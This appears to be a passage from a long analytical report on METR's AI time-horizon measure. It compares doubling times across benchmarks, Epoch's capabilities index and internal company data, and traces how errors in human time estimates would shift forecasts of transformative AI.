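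The 1.9-month doubling time comes from systems before Opus 4.5, so it excludes the most extreme value. Still, this kind of horizon becomes infinite once an AI system is ahead of people on short tasks and its success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer. The horizon's growth must therefore speed up as AI systems approach the baseliners' level, even if the systems improve at a constant rate. The 1.9-month figure describes how quickly AI was catching up with one group of contractors, and METR could have found a different pace with another group.

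## Whether other benchmarks and measures show the same growth

If METR's trend came from quirks in one set of human times, benchmarks with other sources of human time should give different doubling times. Researchers have calculated time horizons from times guessed by annotators, a METR researcher and language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures capability without using human times. Most of these measures show rapid growth since 2023, and most of the doubling times are between two and six months. The lengths of the horizons vary far more than the doubling times do.

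### SWE-bench Verified

On one benchmark, guessed times seem to have roughly doubled the measured rate of progress. Annotators for SWE-bench Verified guessed whether each repair would take a person under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. Kwa and colleagues converted these ranges into human times and calculated horizons for six AI models. The horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

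| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

The step from Claude 3 Opus to o1 therefore counts as 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and 5.9 on SWE-bench Verified.

Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' instructions may explain the difference. The guesses left out the time an engineer needs to learn the code, which matters most for short repairs. METR assigned 3.9 minutes to repairs in the shortest category, but its baseliners averaged 32.9 minutes on the four they tried. For repairs of one to four hours, METR assigned 120 minutes and the baseliners averaged 132.

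The assigned times thus differ by a factor of 31 between the two categories, but the measured times differ by a factor of only 4. Under the earlier formula for errors that grow with task length, these ratios give a γ of about 2.5. Correcting for this error would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 170, more than enough to close the gap with METR's tasks. Six repairs are too few to establish the size of the error, and AI developers may also have made unusually fast progress on this popular benchmark. But the comparison shows that guessed times can substantially distort a growth rate, even when they are reasonable answers to the question the annotators were asked.

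METR's conversion probably added to the problem. The annotators said only "under 15 minutes", which METR converted to 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15. Claude 3 Opus's horizon is also shorter than any human time in the benchmark, so estimating it requires extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's driver-assistance software. The median doubling time was about 4 months, with a range of 2.5 to 17 months. Tesla's software improved most slowly, and METR's write-up puts its doubling time nearer 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

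The human times came from very different places:

| Benchmark or data | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | Annotators' guesses |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | A researcher's rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | A researcher timed himself on sample questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | The exam's 180 minutes, divided among 15 questions |
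| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Average of two experts' time annotations |
| OSWorld | Using a computer by sight | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of the tasks |
| RLBench | Controlling a robot arm | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla | Driving | Distance between driver interventions, at assumed speeds |

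Kwa is the researcher in the LiveCodeBench and MATH rows, and he also drew on his experience of the AIME exam to divide up its 180 minutes. The doubling times depend more on the ratio between the lengths of hard and easy problems than on whether Kwa is unusually fast. His rule of thumb makes a hard LiveCodeBench problem five times as long as an easy one, but AI success falls so steeply between them that the ratio would have to be about 40 to match the pattern on METR's tasks. METR thinks such a large ratio is unlikely and suspects that the hard problems are hard for reasons other than length. If the ratio were 40, the same AI progress would amount to 2.3 times as many doublings.

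Many benchmark developers publish only an overall score for each AI system, which doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For those benchmarks, METR assumed that success falls as steeply as it does on its own TH1 tasks and chose the horizon that matched the overall score. On LiveCodeBench, where METR had enough data to check, this approximation gave faster growth than a full fit. It also reproduced METR's original horizons to within a factor of two, and usually to within 25%, but that was an easier test because the assumed steepness came from those same tasks.

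In programming, mathematics and science questions, the best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes. In computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind but growing at a similar rate. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, so the short horizons in computer use may have had little to do with task length.

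METR gave no time horizon for video questions, where length barely affects AI success. Extrapolating Gemini 1.5 Pro's results would have given it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. On GPQA Diamond, models' success also stopped depending on human time as they approached the top score, so METR left some of those models out.

Benchmarks may favor tasks on which AI improves faster than it does on other work. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that designers may prefer fields where they expect AI to improve soon. These benchmarks mostly leave out management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

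### Human times guessed by language models

WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks, such as training a program to recognise shapes hidden among random points. Its creator couldn't afford to time people, so four AI models guessed how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each task. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the resulting time horizons rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They doubled about every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months.

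The fairest comparison is with METR's TH1.1 doubling time for models since 2023, which is 131 days, or 4.3 months. The two growth rates agree well, given that the benchmarks have different tasks and no human times in common. But the horizons themselves are longer on WeirdML, about three times METR's for Opus 4.6 and about four times for GPT-5.

The models' guesses often differed widely, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. As a check, the benchmark's creator estimated times for three tasks before looking at the guesses. The creator's times were about a third of the models' times for the lowest score and about an eighth for the highest. Adjusting all the guesses to match these estimates lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months, because the models' apparent overestimates grew with the length of the task. The adjustment also brought the horizons close to METR's, though the creator thinks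 this is probably a coincidence.

The adjustment may not have improved the time estimates. If human time predicts difficulty for AI, a system's horizon should be about the same whether it is calculated from the low scores or the high ones. GPT-5's horizon was shorter on the high scores, and the adjustment widened the gap. The creator suggests that a job that needs a brilliant insight may take people as long as one that needs a lot of routine code, while AI has a much bigger advantage in the second.

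A language model's time estimate is useful evidence, but it isn't independent of human estimates or of AI performance. These models learned from what people wrote about programming, including how long they expected jobs to take or said they took, so the models' estimates may reflect the same rounding and omit the same routine steps. Averaging four models' estimates helps little if all four learned from much of the same text.

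The WeirdML instructions linked the time estimates to AI performance more directly. For each task, the models received programs written by AI systems, along with their scores, and the instructions said that these illustrated how difficult the scores were to reach. Where no AI system had reached a score, there was no example, so a model could reasonably infer that the score was difficult to reach and guess a long human time. The guesses would then partly reflect what is hard for AI, which would make human time look like a better predictor of AI success than it is. This could also lengthen the longest estimates. Estimates from raters who never saw the AI results would provide a cleaner test.

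### An index without human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids these problems by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score poorly on it. The calculation is a form of item response theory:

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so their capabilities differ by 3 units. Models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, note that this method uses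 no information about time or computing power.

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

If inflated human times for long tasks had caused the acceleration in METR's time horizon, we would expect the time horizon to have accelerated more than ECI, which doesn't use human times. It accelerated less, which is some evidence that inflated times didn't cause the acceleration, but only if a one-point gain in ECI represents about the same improvement throughout the scale.

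Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) ran a more careful test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a newer version of WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight types of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the next six months of results. They repeated this with progressively more data.

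The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

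WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The ECI can therefore support the claim that progress sped up around 2024, but it can't confirm any particular doubling time because it isn't measured in minutes or hours. Only human times can turn its points into doublings, as with the ability scores that Fithian and Nguyen computed from METR's own data. The index also can't show that a 12-hour horizon is really 12 hours long.

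Lewis doubts that the ECI can establish an acceleration. The size of each step in capability depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, and other curves can fit the scores too. Benchmark designers also adapt their tests to the models they want to compare. If new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of difficulty, small improvements in AI could produce large jumps in score. The calculation can separate this effect from real progress only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis therefore thinks the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizon might be a shared artefact of measurement.

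This objection weakens exact comparisons of growth rates more than it weakens the evidence for the acceleration itself. Lewis accepts that changing the assumed curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The benchmarks could have produced the near-doubling in the ECI's growth only if their character had changed considerably in about the same year that reasoning models appeared. That is possible, but the reasoning models themselves are a more natural explanation.

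Neither Epoch analysis covers the whole of 2026, when estimated human times became most important to METR's results. Some later evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. In November, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's estimate of the speed-up in scores on AECI, a benchmark measure used at Anthropic. The cause is uncertain, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's doubling times show no comparable speed-up between January's figures and those of Kinniment and colleagues, although the two sets of figures come from different task suites.

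### Evidence closer to ordinary work

Horizons on real work are much shorter than those on benchmarks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon is about 50 minutes when the tests decide what counts as success and about 8 minutes when maintainers do.

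The human times were the same in both calculations, so a stricter standard alone shortened the horizon about sixfold. The exact factor is uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, which human programmers normally do.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger challenge to both the length and the growth of METR's horizons, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, a conversion from ECI scores to METR's scale gave the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratios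 fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion. A horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success is about as long as the best 50% horizon that METR measured in November, and 80% horizons have usually been a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. An 80% horizon of 5 or 6 hours would be more plausible, but that is still 25 to 30 times OpenAI's internal figure. The slower growth is harder to explain, but the data cover only four months at one company. People also tend to give AI harder jobs as it improves, which could affect the measured growth.

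### How independent the checks are

The growth rates agree better than the human times behind them do:

| Measure | Source of human times | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1 | Mostly timed baseliners | 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months |
| METR's TH1.1 | Timed baseliners and more estimates | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' guesses | Late 2023 to 2024 | 2.3 months |
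| METR's cross-domain study | Mixed, mostly rough | Varies by benchmark | Median about 4 months |
| WeirdML | Language models' guesses | June 2023 to February 2026 | 4.8 months |
| WeirdML, adjusted | The same guesses, scaled to one person's estimates | June 2023 to February 2026 | 5.7 months |

This makes it very unlikely that METR's baseliners alone created the exponential trend. But agreement on doubling times is a fairly weak test of the time estimates, because only errors that change with task length affect doubling times, and different sources may share those errors. If METR's researchers and WeirdML's language models both overestimate how long tasks take, and do so more for long tasks than short ones, their doubling times will agree and both will be too short.

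The measures also share data. METR took its AI scores for SWE-bench Verified, GPQA Diamond and Mock AIME from Epoch, and Epoch used a version of Mock AIME in its mathematics index. WeirdML, which METR supports, has its own time horizon, contributes to the ECI, and supplied one of Epoch's four tests of acceleration. Because of these overlaps, there are fewer separate confirmations than charts, though the overlaps don't make the results wrong.

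Shared training targets are probably a bigger problem. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where AI companies have deliberately tried to improve their models. A computer can check most answers in these fields, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting them right. Progress could therefore accelerate on every programming and mathematics benchmark at once, whether or not the benchmark uses human time estimates, while AI improved at a different rate on other work.

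A more independent check would time people on long tasks in a field where answers are hard to verify, then test several generations of AI on the same tasks. The closest study so far, by Mertens and colleagues, covered tasks from many occupations. However, it relied on workers' estimates of how long tasks take, and these predicted AI success too weakly to give a meaningful doubling time.

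## What the errors do to forecasts of transformative AI

A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons needs three numbers: the current horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon at which AI would become transformative (the threshold). The wait follows from them:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

METR's threshold is one working month, or 167 hours. The best public systems of November 2026 have horizons of up to 27 hours, about 2.6 doublings below that. Horizons would reach the threshold around September 2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 at the older doubling time of seven months.

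### Errors in the level and errors in the pace

If every human time is too long by a factor of k, the true horizon is METR's figure divided by k, and AI will reach the threshold log₂(k) doubling times later than forecast. The 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered would shift the date by about 4 months at the current pace and 8 months at the older one. The table converts other changes into months in the same way. The first is a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent systems' horizons up to a quarter too long before METR (2026) corrected it.

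| Change | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months per doubling | Shift at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting METR's curve-fitting mistake | up to 1.25 | 1.2 months later | 2.3 months later |
| Counting baseliners' failed attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier | 2.5 to 3.9 months earlier |
| Correcting Claude Opus 4.6's horizon for noise | 1.56 | 2.3 months later | 4.5 months later |
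| Baseliners unusually slow or fast on every task | 2.3 | 4.3 months either way | 8.4 months either way |
| A tenfold error in every human time | 10 | 12 months either way | 23 months either way |

These shifts are small because exponential growth soon makes up for any fixed-factor error in the time estimates. They disappear if the forecaster sets the threshold in METR's own units. For example, someone who expects AI to be transformative once it completes half the tasks that METR would label "167 hours" doesn't need those tasks to actually take people 167 hours.

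An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead one extrapolates, because it affects every doubling along the way. Starting from 27 hours, the waits are:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months | At 5 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 31 months | 43 months |
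| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months | 39 months | 55 months |

Overestimating the length of only the longest tasks distorts forecasts the most, because it makes the current horizon too long and the doubling time too short. If those tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the current horizon falls from 27 hours to 13.5 and the doubling time rises from 4.2 months to 5.3. The wait for a one-month horizon then grows from 11 months to 19, and the wait for a one-year horizon from 26 months to 38.

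### METR's one-month forecast

METR chose one month partly because new employees need about that long to learn a job. Its other reason was Ngo's argument, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, that an AI able to outperform most experts who are given a month could write large applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries.

When extrapolated, the trend from 2019 to early 2025 reached one-month tasks in 2030, while the faster trend since 2024 reached them three years earlier, in 2027. Doubling every human time estimate would have moved the 2030 date by only seven months.

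In the later piece for METR, Kwa called the long-run doubling time and the 2030 date the most important numbers in the original paper, and thought the paper had done well on them. Progress since then fits the 2027 date better. To reach 167 hours by the end of 2027, horizons now have to double every 5.1 months, which is slower than METR's latest estimate of the pace. But if the longest human times are twice what they should be, horizons have to double every 3.7 months, and they have really been doubling at nearer 5.3 months. So progress looks fast enough to meet the 2027 date only if METR's estimates for long tasks are roughly right.

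### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", asked experts and experienced forecasters what horizon would correspond to a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs at least as well as the best humans. The answers varied widely. One expert's estimate averaged six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours (two work-years). The ends of that range are eight doublings apart, which would take 29 months at the current pace.

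Forecaster Eli Lifland doubted that METR's tasks were a good proxy for real work, and thought AI might need a horizon of up to 1,200 years on them before it could handle real projects of a few months. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach even that threshold only about four years after the one-month threshold. Still, disagreement about the threshold changes the forecast date much more than any plausible uniform error in human times.

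The shape of future growth is even more contentious. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time D, n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

With D at 3.6 months, the horizon takes 17 months to grow from 27 to 2,000 hours if r is 0.9, 22 months if r is 1 (steady exponential growth), and 29 months if r is 1.1. If r is below 1, the wait never exceeds D ÷ (1 − r), however many doublings there are, so at 0.9 the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

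The AI Futures Project gives a reason to expect r to be below 1. People manage long projects by planning, organising and learning new skills as they go, and someone who can do this for a year can probably do it for ten. An AI may therefore need more new skills to get from one second to one day than from one year to 100,000 years, even though both are increases of roughly 100,000 times. The usual counterargument is diminishing returns.

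Kwa agrees that the horizon of a fully general AI would be infinite, so growth must eventually outpace an exponential, but told METR's readers that there is little data on how quickly this will happen. In the AI Futures model, changing one parameter that governs this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Inflated human times for the longest tasks are particularly harmful to such forecasts because they would look like accelerating growth.

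The model's authors have revised their median dates several times in 2026:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo | Brendan Halstead | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

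The April revision depended heavily on human times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to TH1.1 and cut the median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. In a simple extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings a one-year horizon forward by 16 months, while the lower threshold brings the Automated Coder forward by only about 6 months. The full forecasting model is more complicated, but the example shows why switching to a task suite with a faster measured trend mattered.

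By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving May 2028.

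This avoids the problem of timing people on month-long tasks, but it still depends on human judgements of time. Much of the evidence on uplift comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees said how much AI sped them up. Their answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR's 2025 trial found that programmers can get even the direction of such an effect wrong. Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had been growing. That holds if people exaggerate uplift minus one by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate uplift itself by a constant factor. When uplift is close to one, small misjudgements of it have large effects on the apparent growth of uplift minus one. If both survey figures were 20% too high, the true values would be 1.04 and 3.3, and uplift minus one would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold.

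The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), hardly uses time horizons. All its authors expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a more demanding milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

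Errors in human time estimates affect a forecast like this less, but outsiders can't check it as easily. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Cotra's two forecasts of the best horizon at the end of 2026 offer a small test of the method. In January the record was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

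METR then estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, the model had completed 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take one person weeks or months. In March, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

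METR's November figure of up to 27 hours may not confirm the January forecast, though it appears to. Kinniment and colleagues used TH2, whereas Cotra had in mind tasks like those in the older suites. A new suite can change horizons a lot, as METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 showed.

TH2 seems to give shorter horizons than the old suite. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and nine months of doubling every 3.6 months should have multiplied the best horizon by 5.7, from 12 hours to 68. Starting from the noise-corrected figure of 7.6 hours gives 43 hours. These are rough guesses at what METR would have reported in November with a longer version of the old suite. Both are above Cotra's 80th percentile from January and well below 100 hours, so neither forecast would look very accurate. Alternatively, progress since February may have been slower than METR's doubling time suggests. Testing the same AI systems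 on both suites would help to settle this.

Cotra's two medians differ by at least a factor of four, which is only about seven months of progress at the current pace.

### Is a month-long project one task?

Cotra also doubts that human time remains a meaningful measure for tasks this long, because longer tasks tend to be easier to divide among people. Several people debugging one failing test would only get in each other's way. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, though its parts still affect one another. A month-long software project often benefits from being split up, and people nearly always divide projects that take years of work among several teams.

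A project that takes one person a year may be a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task, and by the same logic, a year-long project that splits fully into separate tasks is only as long as the longest of them.

If most large projects were like this, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on software projects of any size. Some AI agents would manage the work and hand out the pieces to others. At the current pace, AI agents would reach 80-hour tasks in less than six months, compared with 22 months for tasks that take a full work-year, if we ignore the difference between succeeding half the time and succeeding consistently.

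Cotra thinks splitting long projects into self-contained pieces probably won't fully work, because projects benefit when everyone understands the bigger picture. Splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Some work is also hard to divide, such as a mathematician's year of work on a single conjecture. But AI agents are cheap to run and patient, and could keep far more detailed records than human teams keep.

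One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. Suppose two projects would each take one person 2,000 hours. The first splits into 25 independent parts of 80 hours, so a team of 25 finishes it in two working weeks. The second is the mathematician's conjecture, which extra people can't speed up, so it takes the team 25 times as long.

Teams and individuals take nearly the same time on short tasks, but teams are often much faster on long ones, so a trend measured in team time would rise more slowly at the recent end. If team time better reflects what is hard for AI, horizons measured in individual time could soon rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. That would be another reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth in measured horizons, and to infer less from it about AI ability.

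Team time would be even harder to measure than individual time. METR would need to pay whole teams to do the tasks or rely on estimates of how long teams would take. Those estimates would have to account for coordination, which outsiders overlooked in the Lego study.

The meaning of a very long horizon is unclear. In the METR piece, Kwa calls speculation about such horizons "fraught" and asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. That question can't be answered with METR's older suites, because their tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation with a human, while most months-long work is collaborative.

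### Forecasts that require high reliability

Companies can't hand over much important work to an AI that fails half the time. Kwa writes that some tasks, where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, need success rates of 98% or more. Forecasts for high success rates depend much more on the assumed shape of the success curve than forecasts for a 50% rate do.

In METR's formula, the horizon for a success probability p is

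h × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(−1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Here is what different values of β imply for a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours:

| β | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait until the 99% horizon is 27 hours, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 24 months |
| 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 2.7 hours | 46 seconds | 40 months |

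These values are all realistic. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6. The systems in the original paper had β values between roughly 0.8 and 1.

Other curves also fit METR's data. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The definition of "80%" makes a larger difference. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an analysis by Moss that separates success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length, which changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. A few unusually hard tasks can lower the average even if the system nearly always completes a typical one. At the current pace, a tenfold difference corresponds to a year of growth in the horizon.

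Kwa explains that METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a system improves on tasks it completes 20% of the time, its calculated 80% horizon can fall. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% of tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero. Random error in human times adds to these problems by flattening the curve.

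AI's reliability on long projects also depends on whether the risk of failure changes as the work proceeds. If the risk were the same for every minute of human working time, an AI that completed half of 27-hour tasks would complete 99% of 23-minute tasks. Several researchers noticed that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks and concluded that AI agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao proves that the success curve can't establish this. The curve would flatten in the same way if the risk were constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others, because the riskier tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths.

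Repeated attempts at the same task contain more information. Zhao used METR's data, with some assumptions that the data can't confirm, and found evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading systems in TH1. In TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Repeated attempts also suggest that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. That length was about 2.3 times shorter than the system's 50% horizon for a single attempt. If chance alone decided each run, it would be about 8 times shorter, with β at 0.8. A company may therefore be able to find kinds of work that an AI does reliably long before its average 99% horizon reaches a useful length.

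### From self-contained tasks to whole jobs

Even with perfect human times, all these forecasts could be wrong about transformative AI, because benchmark tasks differ from jobs. Data from inside AI companies suggest that this difference is larger than most errors in human times. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks related to inference (running trained models).

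A 46% success rate at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, about a tenth of METR's best figure. The human times behind that success rate are probably no better than METR's, since researchers who delegate a task don't find out how long it would have taken them. If the horizon on real work stays at a tenth of the benchmark horizon, forecasts for real work should be a year later at the current pace. The gap is wider at 80% success, where the 33-fold and 41-fold differences that Naam calculated for OpenAI and Google amount to a delay of about a year and a half.

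A constant gap would only delay the forecast, but a growing one would also make the doubling time wrong for real work. Naam believes the gap is growing. Faisal reports that, by Naam's figures, the AI 2027 scenario now overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100, about three times the factor in June. Part of the reason may be that automatic rewards are harder to use in training when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes in its account of METR's November results.

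Other tests closer to real jobs also support the sceptics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two lead its capabilities index. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double how much work AI can take over. An AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes people longer.

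The case for short timelines is that AI doesn't need to do whole jobs to change the pace of research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results, but they write code faster and run more experiments.

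Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, also compared the scenario with reality and concluded that AI's effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of it. They and Naam can both be right, because Naam looks at the length of tasks that AI completes reliably, while they look at how much faster research is going. A laboratory could speed up a great deal by running thousands of short, unreliable attempts and having people pick out the good ones. The size of that speedup depends on how much of the remaining work is judgement, such as choosing which question to study.

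METR's new suite includes a few tasks of that kind. According to Faisal, every model's attempt to design a useful AI evaluation was "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has reached "borderline above the bar". METR still couldn't use any of the designs. With so few of these tasks, it is hard to predict how fast AI will improve at them.
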